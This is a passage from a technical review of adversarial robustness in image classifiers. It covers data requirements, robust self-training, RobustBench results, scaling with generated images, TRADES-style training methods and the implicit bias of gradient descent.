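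The gap also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues constructed a second distribution in which every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with its class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to ±1 undoes every perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs only one example. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, and adding a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of digits needed for robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the layer made no significant difference. MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels are probably part of why making a model robust reduces its accuracy so little on that dataset.

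On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did, as the theory suggests. But none of this explains why adversarial training should reduce standard accuracy, because a shortage of data could leave a model fragile without making it worse on ordinary inputs.

### How a correct extra example can raise the error

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) study linear regression without noise, where the learner picks the smallest weight vector that fits the data exactly. Their smallest example has three coordinates.

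Let the true weights be $(1,0,1)$, and let the attacker add or subtract the vector $(1,1,-1)$. This never changes the true output, because $1+0-1=0$, so the true function is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The input coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean zero, and the first has variance 1 and the second variance 10.

The learner has one training example, $(0,0,1)$ with target 1. The smallest weights that fit it are $(0,0,1)$. Only the first weight is wrong, and the average squared error on new inputs is 1.

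Now we add a perturbed copy of the example, $(1,1,0)$, whose correct target is still 1. To fit it, the first two weights must sum to 1, and the smallest such weights split the total evenly, giving $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,1)$. The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was right by default, is now wrong by a half. Because the second coordinate varies much more than the first, the standard error rises to $\tfrac14\cdot1+\tfrac14\cdot10=2.75$.

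The attacker's shift doesn't change the new predictor's output, so its robust error is also 2.75, compared with about 3.6 for the original predictor. Adding one correctly labelled example therefore improved robustness but reduced accuracy.

For true weights $\theta_1,\theta_2$ with a positive sum and variances $\lambda_1,\lambda_2$, the added example does harm exactly when

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1-3\theta_2)>\lambda_1(3\theta_1-\theta_2),$$

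which here reads $10>3$. The general theorem splits the reduction in standard error into two terms, $v^\top\Sigma v+2w^\top\Sigma v$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs, $v$ is the part of the true weights that the extra data reveal, and $w$ is the part that remains unknown. The term $v^\top\Sigma v$ is never negative, and it measures the benefit of learning $v$. The other term can be negative and can outweigh it: in the example they are 2.75 and −4.5. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the possibly harmful term vanishes and correct extra data cannot hurt. The damage therefore comes from a mismatch. The smallest-weights rule treats all directions alike, while the test error does not.

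More data removes the harm. If the learner also has the ordinary example $(0,1,0)$ with target 0, the second weight must be 0. The perturbed copy then forces the first weight to be 1, and the learner recovers the true function. Without the perturbed copy, it would still have an error of 1. In general, extra points are harmless once the combined data span every direction.

Raghunathan and colleagues show the same effect in curve fitting, using a smooth spline to fit a staircase function. With only a few points from the staircase, ordinary fitting gives a straight line that follows the overall slope well. Adding perturbed copies of those points forces the spline to be flat at each one. Because it is otherwise as smooth as possible, it becomes very inaccurate where there are no data. Their earlier workshop paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), notes that with training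 points along the whole staircase, the robust fit would be more accurate than the straight line.

### Robust self-training

If the problem is that a robust learner goes wrong between training points, the extra points needn't come with labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proposed the following procedure, called robust self-training:

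1. Train a network in the standard way on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a much larger set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets, treating the generated labels as correct.

The standard network is fragile, but it only has to label unaltered images, and it is accurate on those. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, give a reason why that accuracy should be enough. They split robust risk into an accuracy part and a stability part. The stability part measures whether predictions change under perturbation, which can be checked without labels.

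In the three-coordinate example, unlabelled inputs show that the second coordinate varies more than the first. Robust self-training picks the predictor that fits the labelled example, ignores the attacker's shift and otherwise agrees as closely as possible with the standard predictor on typical inputs. The first two weights must again sum to 1, but putting most of that total on the first now gives closer agreement. The result is $(\tfrac{10}{11},\tfrac1{11},1)$, whose standard and robust errors are both about 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the resulting predictor never has a higher standard error than the standard predictor, and its robust error equals its standard error.

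They then tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 additional images. The attack was 20-step PGD at radius 8/255.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
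| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Both kinds of accuracy improved over adversarial training without the extra images. The generated labels matter, since a method that just penalised unstable predictions on the unlabelled images reached only 83.2% standard and 56.5% robust accuracy. A more carefully tuned attack by Carmon and colleagues reduced the TRADES version's robust accuracy from 63.1% to 62.5%.

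Robust self-training's standard accuracy should be compared with that of standard self-training, which used the same images. PGD training lowered standard accuracy by 7.9 points without those images and by 4.6 points with them. The smaller drop is still well above zero, its value in the linear theorem. The experiments came closer to the theorem at small radii, where robust self-training had a lower standard error than ordinary standard training at every training-set size tried.

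Raghunathan and colleagues also tried rotations and small shifts of the image instead of pixel perturbations. With these changes, adversarial training did not hurt standard accuracy, and robust self-training raised it further, from 95.0% to 95.8%.

Carmon and colleagues had already shown that, in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, unlabelled examples can replace the extra labelled examples that robustness would otherwise need. If $n_0$ labelled examples give reasonable standard accuracy, the same number of labels, up to a constant factor, is enough for high robust accuracy, provided the learner also has about $n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ unlabelled examples.

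*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tests how much labels matter on SVHN by hiding the labels of 531,000 extra training images. Robust accuracy at radius 4/255 was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with them unlabelled and 86.4% with their true labels. Standard accuracy in the same three cases was 94.7%, 97.1% and 97.5%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10, where unlabelled images gave more than 95% of the robustness gain from the same number of labelled ones.

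Carmon and colleagues took their unlabelled images from the collection of 80 million small images of which CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset. They trained a classifier to pick the images that most resembled CIFAR-10's ten classes. The method still gave noticeable gains when half of the images were irrelevant. Returns diminished, with the first 100,000 images giving about half the benefit of all 500,000, but the researchers caution that tuning problems make this trend hard to interpret.

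### When more data widens the gap

The gap need not shrink steadily. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, analysed Gaussian classes like those above, using a loss that is linear in the classifier's score. For a single feature $x$ with mean $\mu y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, let $u$ be the average of $yx$ over the training examples. Standard training gives the feature the largest allowed weight, $W$, with the sign of $u$. Adversarial training chooses the weight $w$ that maximises $wu-\varepsilon|w|$, so the weight is zero unless $|u|>\varepsilon$.

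When $\mu=1$, $\sigma=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.8$, the expected gap in standard loss is only 0.03 (in units of $W\mu$) with one example, because both methods are close to guessing. With 25 examples, standard training nearly always has the right sign, but $u$ still often falls below 0.8, which makes adversarial training discard a useful feature, and the gap rises to 0.30. It falls to 0.16 with 100 examples and 0.02 with 400. As $\varepsilon$ approaches $\mu$, the gap keeps growing up to an arbitrarily large number of examples. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\mu$, the gap never stops growing and approaches a positive limit, because with more data adversarial training more reliably discards the feature, which the attacker can reverse. This last case is an inherent conflict, so only the temporary widening complicates the claim that the conflict comes from too little data.

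(The formula of Chen and colleagues reverses the feature's sign when $|u|<\varepsilon$, even though a weight of zero has a lower robust loss under their own definition. Correcting this halves the gap they report but does not change when it rises and falls.)

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied the robust model's standard loss instead of the gap. They report that as the training set grows, this loss falls if the model is trained against a weak attacker, eventually rises if the attacker is strong, and falls, rises and falls again if the attacker's strength is in between. Their theorem for the intermediate case relies on the same formula, and with a weight of zero the loss simply falls whenever $\varepsilon<\mu$.

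Their simulations are better evidence that more data can hurt. At intermediate radii, the error rate of a simple threshold classifier rose and then fell as data was added. For a support vector machine on two features with means of 1, standard loss kept rising with more data at a radius of only 0.7, where the attacker cannot reverse either feature. These problems all have only one or two dimensions, so they show that the effect is possible, but not that it occurs with photographs.

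### How quickly robust accuracy grows with data

Even if enough data would remove the conflict, the amount could be impossible to collect. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct an extreme case. The first $d-1$ coordinates are each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. The last coordinate equals the label multiplied by a tiny number, so a standard classifier can be perfectly accurate using that coordinate alone. A perfectly robust and accurate classifier also exists, but it has to compute the arbitrary function because an attacker can erase the last coordinate. Learning that function requires seeing nearly every combination of the first $d-1$ coordinates. With $d=31$ there are about a billion combinations. A million training examples cover at most 0.1% of them, so on average over all such functions, robust accuracy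 can barely exceed 50%.

CIFAR-10 somewhat resembles this. Prach and Lampert sorted the directions in the images by how much the data vary along them and removed the 512 with the most variance. Only about 2% of the total variance was left, but a standard network trained on the remainder reached about 85% test accuracy. The 16 directions with the most variance contain 72% of it, and a network trained on those alone reached only 43%. Much of the information that is easiest to learn from therefore lies in directions that a small perturbation can overwrite. Ilyas and colleagues had argued something similar about non-robust features in general, but these are linear directions, and the variance along them is easy to measure.

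Prach and Lampert measured how robustness grows with training set size, using networks whose output never changes by more than the input does in ℓ2 distance. If the correct class's score exceeds every other by more than $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, no perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can change the answer. The share of test images that pass this check is the certified robust accuracy. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, so a weak attack cannot inflate it.

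They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes over the smaller ones to keep the total computation equal. Each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Extra computation on the same data helped much less. The results across CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 and MNIST looked like parts of one S-shaped curve, which starts flat near chance, rises roughly with the logarithm of the training set size and levels off near 100%.

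One of their CIFAR-10 networks had a certified robust accuracy of 61.7%. If each doubling of the training data added five points, reaching 90% would take nearly six more doublings, or about 2.5 million images instead of 50,000. The true number is probably higher, since each doubling adds less as accuracy rises. Generating images is one way to get that many.

### What should happen to the gap

If the conflict comes from too little data, the gap in standard accuracy between standard and adversarial training on the same images should eventually shrink towards zero as images are added. If the conflict is inherent, the gap should settle at some positive value.

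On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap shrank as they added labelled images. It also fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points with unlabelled images. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, however, the gap grew with more data. The single-feature calculation is consistent with both results, since it allows the gap to grow before it vanishes. But this also makes the prediction hard to refute, because a gap that is still widening at 50,000 images might close at five million. Raghunathan and colleagues leave open whether enough unlabelled data would eliminate the trade-off.

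## What robustness costs in accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for image classifiers meant to resist adversarial attacks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues started it in 2020. Each track fixes a data set, a norm and a perturbation radius, and tests every model with the same attack, AutoAttack. The leaderboard compares finished models rather than training methods, and lists each model's standard accuracy, robust accuracy, architecture, year and whether it used extra training data.

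On RobustBench, standard and robust accuracy have risen together. In 2017 the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% standard accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under PGD. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the ℓ∞ track, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), has 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which is a harder test than PGD. The more robust models in that track also tend to have higher standard accuracy. The ten most robust average 93.7%, compared with 87.5% for all 98.

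However, nearly all of them are still less accurate than comparable networks with standard training. A larger network or more training data can improve both clean and robust accuracy without removing the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training causes.

### The gap to ordinary networks

Papers on robust models usually compare them with earlier robust models. In July 2026, Bunzel instead compared all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench tracks with ordinary networks. One set of these baselines came from Papers with Code, a site that collects published results, and another had the same architecture as the robust model. One of the data sets was CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

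| Track | Models | Mean standard accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to the best ordinary model | Mean gap to the same architecture (number of models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 points | 7.9 points (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 points | 4.0 points (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 points | 14.0 points (10) |
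| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points (30) |

The accuracy gap depends heavily on the baseline. On ImageNet it averages 17.9 points against the best ordinary model but only 9.5 against the median one. The gap to the best model partly reflects a better architecture and more data, so the last column is closer to the accuracy lost through adversarial training.

The gap in standard accuracy between robust and ordinary models has narrowed, though not steadily. New robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 87.0% standard accuracy in 2019, 84.6% in 2020, 93.2% in 2023 and 91.4% in 2024. On ImageNet the average rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. Bunzel found no RobustBench model newer than 2024, so these figures don't cover more recent research.

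*VanillaBench* is a single-author preprint, and some of its numbers need care. Many of the architectures have no published standard accuracy, so 94 of the 184 matched models use a related network's accuracy as a proxy baseline. The last column of the table leaves these models out. The proxies can be too low. WideResNet-70-16, a popular network with 70 layers and 16 times the basic width, gets the much smaller WideResNet-40-8 as its proxy, whose standard accuracy of 95.34% is below even the 96.0% of WideResNet-28-10.

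This helps explain an inconsistency in the paper. Bunzel calls the gap universally negative but reports two models that beat their matched baselines, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 attack and by 0.39 points on ImageNet, and mentions a third that is 0.17 points ahead in the ℓ2 track. Both ℓ2 comparisons use proxy baselines, and every robust model in that track with an exact match is at least 0.84 points less accurate than its baseline. The ImageNet model has an exact match according to the paper, but for some ImageNet networks Bunzel deliberately used weights from an older training recipe even though better ones were available.

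Several figure captions also contradict the tables. One lists 64% as the highest standard accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, although the average in the tables is 87.5%. Another lists standard accuracies on CIFAR-100 between 79% and 95%, although the average in the tables is 66.6%. The tables are more reliable because they agree with each other and with the text's descriptions of individual models.

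Even when a robust model and its baseline have exactly the same architecture, the accuracy gap between them reflects more than adversarial training. Many of the baselines come from the papers that introduced the architectures, whereas the best robust models were trained on far more data with newer methods. Standard training would probably benefit from these too, as it did from the extra images in the robust self-training experiments. For the newest models, the matched gaps are therefore more likely to understate the accuracy lost to adversarial training than to overstate it.

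### Hundreds of millions of generated images

Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from artificial training images. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a realistic picture in a series of small steps. Once trained on CIFAR-10, it can produce as many new images as adversarial training needs. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) showed that generated images of higher quality give more robust networks. The paper's WideResNet-70-16 reached 70.69% robust accuracy.

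In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues measured how much robustness depends on network size and on the number and quality of training images. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. To make worse images, they ran the diffusion model for fewer steps. Five steps gave an FID of 35.5, and twenty gave 1.8.

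For perfect images, the formula they fitted is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The loss $L$ combines errors on unaltered and on attacked images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data set grows, but $E$ remains however large both become. With imperfect images, $B$ and $E$ are larger. The fit also predicted the results for two sets of generated images that the researchers had not used to estimate the constants.

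The formula implies that the network and the data set should grow at about the same rate. A hundred times more computation calls for a network about nine times larger and about eleven times as many images. The 2023 network was too large for its data by this standard. Bartoldson and colleagues spent the same computation on a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and reached 71.59% robust accuracy and 93.11% standard accuracy. With more computation, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million samples reached 73.71% and 93.68%. The current leader, at 75.28% robust accuracy, has the same architecture plus a modification called MeanSparse, which is applied after training.

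Most of the networks trained for these records used one real image for every seven generated ones. One network trained only on generated images still reached 71.7% robust accuracy and 93.27% standard accuracy, making it more robust than the 2023 network. The image generator had itself been trained on CIFAR-10, so its images evidently help adversarial training make better use of the information in the original photographs. This fits the explanation that adversarial training fails between training points, where generated images can supply more examples.

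### A plateau near 90%

According to the fitted formula, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect images. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or, by Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate, roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors. That much computation is hundreds of millions of times what their largest run used, so the exact height of the plateau is uncertain. But larger networks and more images won't close the remaining gap with any realistic amount of computation.

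They then tested whether flaws in the networks explained the missing 10% of accuracy. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it already got wrong without the attack. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions of these images and later the originals. On average, their accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the attacked versions. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

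GPT-4 also classified the attacked images, as a fourth rater. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In about 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. One attacked picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to the raters. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

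The three raters, all from the research team, are a small and unusual sample, and the researchers themselves call the study small-scale. The 90.46% is also an upper estimate, because people might have misclassified some of the images that the network got right. Even without a precise estimate, it is clear that the usual radius of 8/255 is not always small enough to preserve the true label. Yang and colleagues did not detect this problem with their distance measurements, because an attacked image can look like another class to people while remaining far from every training image of that class.

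Invalid images limit robust accuracy, but they don't by themselves explain a loss of standard accuracy, since a classifier could still label every unaltered image correctly. They might lower standard accuracy indirectly, through training. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the attacks used during adversarial training also produce invalid images. The network would then be trained on some wrong labels, such as "horse" for a picture that no longer looks like a horse.

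### More data without adversarial training

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) examined whether training on billions of photographs makes ordinary models robust without any special training. It tested 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks did not use gradients and had no limit on how much they could change an image. They changed colours, covered parts of the image with geometric patterns, pasted in other objects, and added blur and similar distortions. The tests also included artistic renditions of the same objects.

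The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. Models with ten times as much training data had a success rate 3.2 points lower on average, but they also tended to be larger. When the researchers separated the two factors, ten times more data was associated with a drop of only 0.46 points, and ten times more parameters with a drop of 12.5 points. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest success rate, 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data did almost as well.

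These results are hard to compare with the RobustBench ones, because a model can handle masks and odd colours well and still fail against a gradient-based attack. The models also differed in architecture and training method, so even the separated effects are only correlations. Still, generated images helped on CIFAR-10 because each one was also attacked during training, whereas here simply collecting more photographs brought little robustness even against cruder changes.

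Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on images overlaid with geometric patterns. The networks could then handle patterns with new shapes, but not patterns with new colours.

### TRADES and the two parts of robust error

More data improves both accuracies, but someone still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. TRADES makes this choice explicit. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, starting from the fact that a classifier can fail on an attacked input in two ways. It may have been wrong before the attack, or it may have been right until the attack changed its answer:

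$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly but that lie within the attacker's reach of the decision boundary. It equals standard accuracy minus robust accuracy. Both natural and boundary error roughly halved between the 2017 network and the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues. Natural error fell from 12.7% to 6.3%, and boundary error fell from 41.5% to 20.0%.

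It is easy to remove the boundary error completely. A classifier that calls every image a frog never changes its answer, but on CIFAR-10 it has a natural error of 90%. TRADES therefore minimises a weighted sum:

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities change under attack and doesn't involve the label. A larger weight $\beta$ puts more emphasis on stable predictions.

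The choice of weight can reverse a comparison between methods. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, trained ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10. TRADES with $\beta=1$ gave 87.9% standard and 40.3% robust accuracy, compared with 84.3% and 44.4% for plain adversarial training. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, report the opposite for the same architecture, with 79.7% and 47.6% for TRADES and 82.9% and 46.7% for plain adversarial training. They presumably used a larger weight. A new method that beats TRADES on one of the two accuracies may therefore just balance them differently. To show that the trade-off has become smaller, it has to improve one without reducing the other.

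### Recent methods that claim a smaller trade-off

*Generalist++* trains two copies of the network, one with standard training and the other with adversarial training. A third copy holds a running average of their weights. After an initial period, both trained copies periodically restart from this average. The average is also the final model, which is therefore no larger than a single network.

The other two methods are based on the idea that adversarial training makes the network too insensitive to perturbations. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, found that after adversarial training, the network's scores changed less when an attack succeeded than when it failed. They conclude that the network has learned the successfully attacked images too thoroughly, and that the problem is the position of the decision boundary. Their method, RPAT, adds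 a penalty for scores that change unevenly along the path from the original image to the attacked one. Halfway along the path, half of the total change should have occurred.

However, a simpler explanation for this observation is that images starting close to the decision boundary need only a small change in their scores to cross it, so successful attacks would tend to involve smaller changes anyway. The penalty may be useful even if the reasoning behind it is wrong.

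*Robust Alignment* starts from an experiment on images so close to the decision boundary that a tenth of the usual perturbation causes an error. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly affected robustness, and weakening it by a suitable amount improved standard accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images reduced robustness. Its method, RAAT, therefore uses weaker attacks near the boundary. It also attacks two altered versions of each image, blends the results, and trains the network to give the blend a prediction blended in the same way.

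The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. Wang and Liu added their penalty to ReBAT, an earlier method. The last row is for comparison.

| Method | Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, in *Generalist++* | WideResNet-32-10 | 87.3% | 46.1% |
| Generalist | WideResNet-32-10 | 91.0% | 52.9% |
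| Adversarial training with weight averaging, in the RPAT paper | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.7% | 52.7% |
| ReBAT | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.3% | 54.8% |
| ReBAT with RPAT | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.8% | 55.0% |
| Plain adversarial training, in *Robust Alignment* | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% | 51.0% |
| RAAT | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% | 51.8% |
| Generated images, by Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

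Generalist's gain looks the largest, but its baseline is weak. Plain adversarial training has 46.1% robust accuracy in that paper and 51.0% in *Robust Alignment*, on a network of similar size. Averaging the weights during adversarial training, which Generalist also does, reaches 52.7% without the second copy. So most of the apparent robustness gain may not come from dividing the work between two copies. The gain of about three points in standard accuracy over weight averaging is more convincing, although the two results come from different papers and slightly different networks. On ImageNet, the method improved a ResNet-50 from 64.0% to 65.5% standard accuracy and from 35.0% to 35.9% robust accuracy.

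RPAT beat ReBAT by 1.5 points in standard accuracy and 0.2 points in robust accuracy. Compared with simple weight averaging, its standard accuracy was 0.9 points lower and its robust accuracy 2.3 points higher, which is a different balance rather than a clear improvement. The penalty did not always help. When Wang and Liu added it to MART, a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently, standard accuracy on a ResNet-18 fell from 77.9% to 75.4% while robust accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

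RAAT raised a ResNet-18's standard accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7% and its robust accuracy from 46.7% to 47.9%. On the larger network in the table, standard accuracy rose by only 0.05 points, well within the variation between runs. Even with RAAT, the ResNet-18's standard accuracy is more than nine points below the 93.0% that Bunzel reports for an ordinary ResNet-18.

All these gains are small compared with the effects of network size and generated images. The three methods might still help when combined with generated images, but the comparisons above don't test this.

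### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead leaves both networks as they are and combines their outputs. It relies on a robust classifier being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, even under attack. It exaggerates this difference with a nonlinear transformation of the robust classifier's scores, then takes a weighted average of the two classifiers' probabilities.

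Suppose the robust classifier has a weight of 0.6 and the ordinary one 0.4. On an attacked image, the ordinary classifier gives a wrong class a probability of 1, while the robust one gives the right class 0.6 and that wrong class 0.3. The weighted average is then 0.58 for the wrong class and 0.36 for the right one. If the transformation first raises the robust classifier's probability for the right class to 0.95 and lowers its probability for the wrong class to 0.03, the average is 0.57 for the right class and 0.42 for the wrong one. On an unaltered image that the robust classifier gets wrong with low confidence, the ordinary classifier can still outweigh it.

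MixedNUTS has 95.2% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, the highest in Bunzel's ℓ∞ track but still 4.27 points below the best ordinary model. On CIFAR-100, its developers report a gain of 7.86 points in standard accuracy for a loss of 0.87 points in robust accuracy. Most training methods lose more robust accuracy for each point of standard accuracy gained, but MixedNUTS requires running two networks. Its results also don't show that a single network could learn to do as well on both measures.

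### When adversarial examples raise accuracy

Adversarial examples can also improve standard accuracy when robustness is not the aim. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) showed this with AdvProp, a method that trains networks on both unaltered and attacked images. Tsipras and colleagues had also mixed the two, but their CIFAR-10 network still lost more than seven points of standard accuracy. AdvProp also changes batch normalisation, which rescales each signal inside the network by its mean and variance over the current batch of images.

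Attacked and unaltered images produce different means and variances, so a single set of normalisation layers must use a compromise between the two. AdvProp uses a separate set for each kind of image and shares all the other weights. At test time it uses only the set for unaltered images. On ImageNet, this raised the standard accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large image network, by 0.7 points and also improved its performance on images with blur, noise and similar distortions. Training on attacked images can therefore improve accuracy on unaltered ones, provided that the network doesn't process both in the same way.

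In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues took networks adversarially trained on ImageNet and adapted them to twelve smaller data sets with standard training, retraining only the last layer in some experiments and the whole network in others. The robust networks had been less accurate than ordinary ones on ImageNet, but they were usually more accurate on the new data sets. The best perturbation radius for the adversarial training varied by data set.

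Adversarial training reduced accuracy on ImageNet but gave the network features that were more useful on other data sets. The score on those data sets was standard accuracy, so the result does not show that the adapted networks were still robust.

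## Where gradient descent goes after the training error reaches zero

A network that classifies every training example correctly could usually do so with many different settings of its weights. These settings can differ greatly in how they handle new inputs and adversarial ones. Gradient descent tends towards some of them even when no term in the loss function favours them, a tendency called implicit bias. For linear classifiers, theorists know exactly which solution it tends towards.

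### Logistic regression on separable data

Data are linearly separable if some linear classifier gets every example right. Logistic regression trains a linear score $w^\top x$ with the two-class version of cross-entropy. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that on separable data, from any starting point and with a small enough step size, the weights after $t$ steps are

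$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|_2^2\ \text{ subject to }\ y_n w^\top x_n\ge1\ \text{for all } n.$$

The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every data set. The vector $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible in ℓ2 distance from the closest training example. The weights therefore grow without bound while their direction converges.

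The closest examples determine the direction because the loss has an exponential tail. An example with score $s$ on the correct side contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-s}$. If two examples have scores of 5 and 10, the closer one contributes about 148 times as much. After the weights double, the scores are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. As the weights keep growing, nearly all of the gradient comes from the closest examples.

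The loss falls roughly as $1/t$ and the length of the weight vector grows as $\log t$. The error in direction shrinks more slowly than the loss, as $1/\log t$. Since $\log t^2=2\log t$, halving that error requires squaring the number of steps.

A case with two examples has an exact solution. Suppose $(1,0)$ is positive and $(0,-2)$ is negative, the loss is $e^{-ys}$, the weights start at zero, and the steps are very small. At training time $t$ the weights are then $w_1=\log(1+t)$ and $w_2=\tfrac12\log(1+4t)$.

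| Training time | Loss | Length of the weight vector | $w_2/w_1$ | Distance from the boundary to the closest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | $1.25\times10^{-3}$ | 8.1 | 0.600 | 0.857 |
| $10^6$ | $1.25\times10^{-6}$ | 15.8 | 0.550 | 0.876 |
| $10^{12}$ | $1.25\times10^{-12}$ | 31.2 | 0.525 | 0.885 |
| Limit | 0 | infinite | 0.500 | 0.894 |

Between times $10^3$ and $10^6$ the loss falls a thousandfold, almost entirely because the weights get larger. Scaling up the weights from time $10^3$ to their length at time $10^6$, without changing their direction, would reduce the loss to $1.43\times10^{-6}$. But only the change in direction moves the boundary, and it increases the distance by only about 2%.

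Increasing the step size as the gradient shrinks speeds this up. The error then falls as $\log t/\sqrt t$ instead of $1/\log t$, according to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018). *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020) cites a later proof of a $1/t$ rate.

The direction the weights approach depends on the optimiser and the loss. In a small experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately, also reached zero training error but did not approach the maximum-margin direction. Gradient descent does not approach that direction either if the tail of the loss is polynomial instead of exponential.

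Growing weights also explain why the loss on held-out data can rise while the model improves. If the maximum-margin classifier gets a held-out example wrong, longer training makes the model more confident in that mistake, and the loss on that example grows as $\log t$. When Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, its validation loss rose from 0.52 at epoch 50 to 1.18 at epoch 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend using validation error rather than validation loss to decide when to stop training.

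However, the experiment is weak evidence that training past zero error improves generalisation. At epoch 400, the network still misclassified 0.07% of the training images, and its validation error was already 9.1%. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, with training error at zero, validation error fell from 8.92% to 8.9%.

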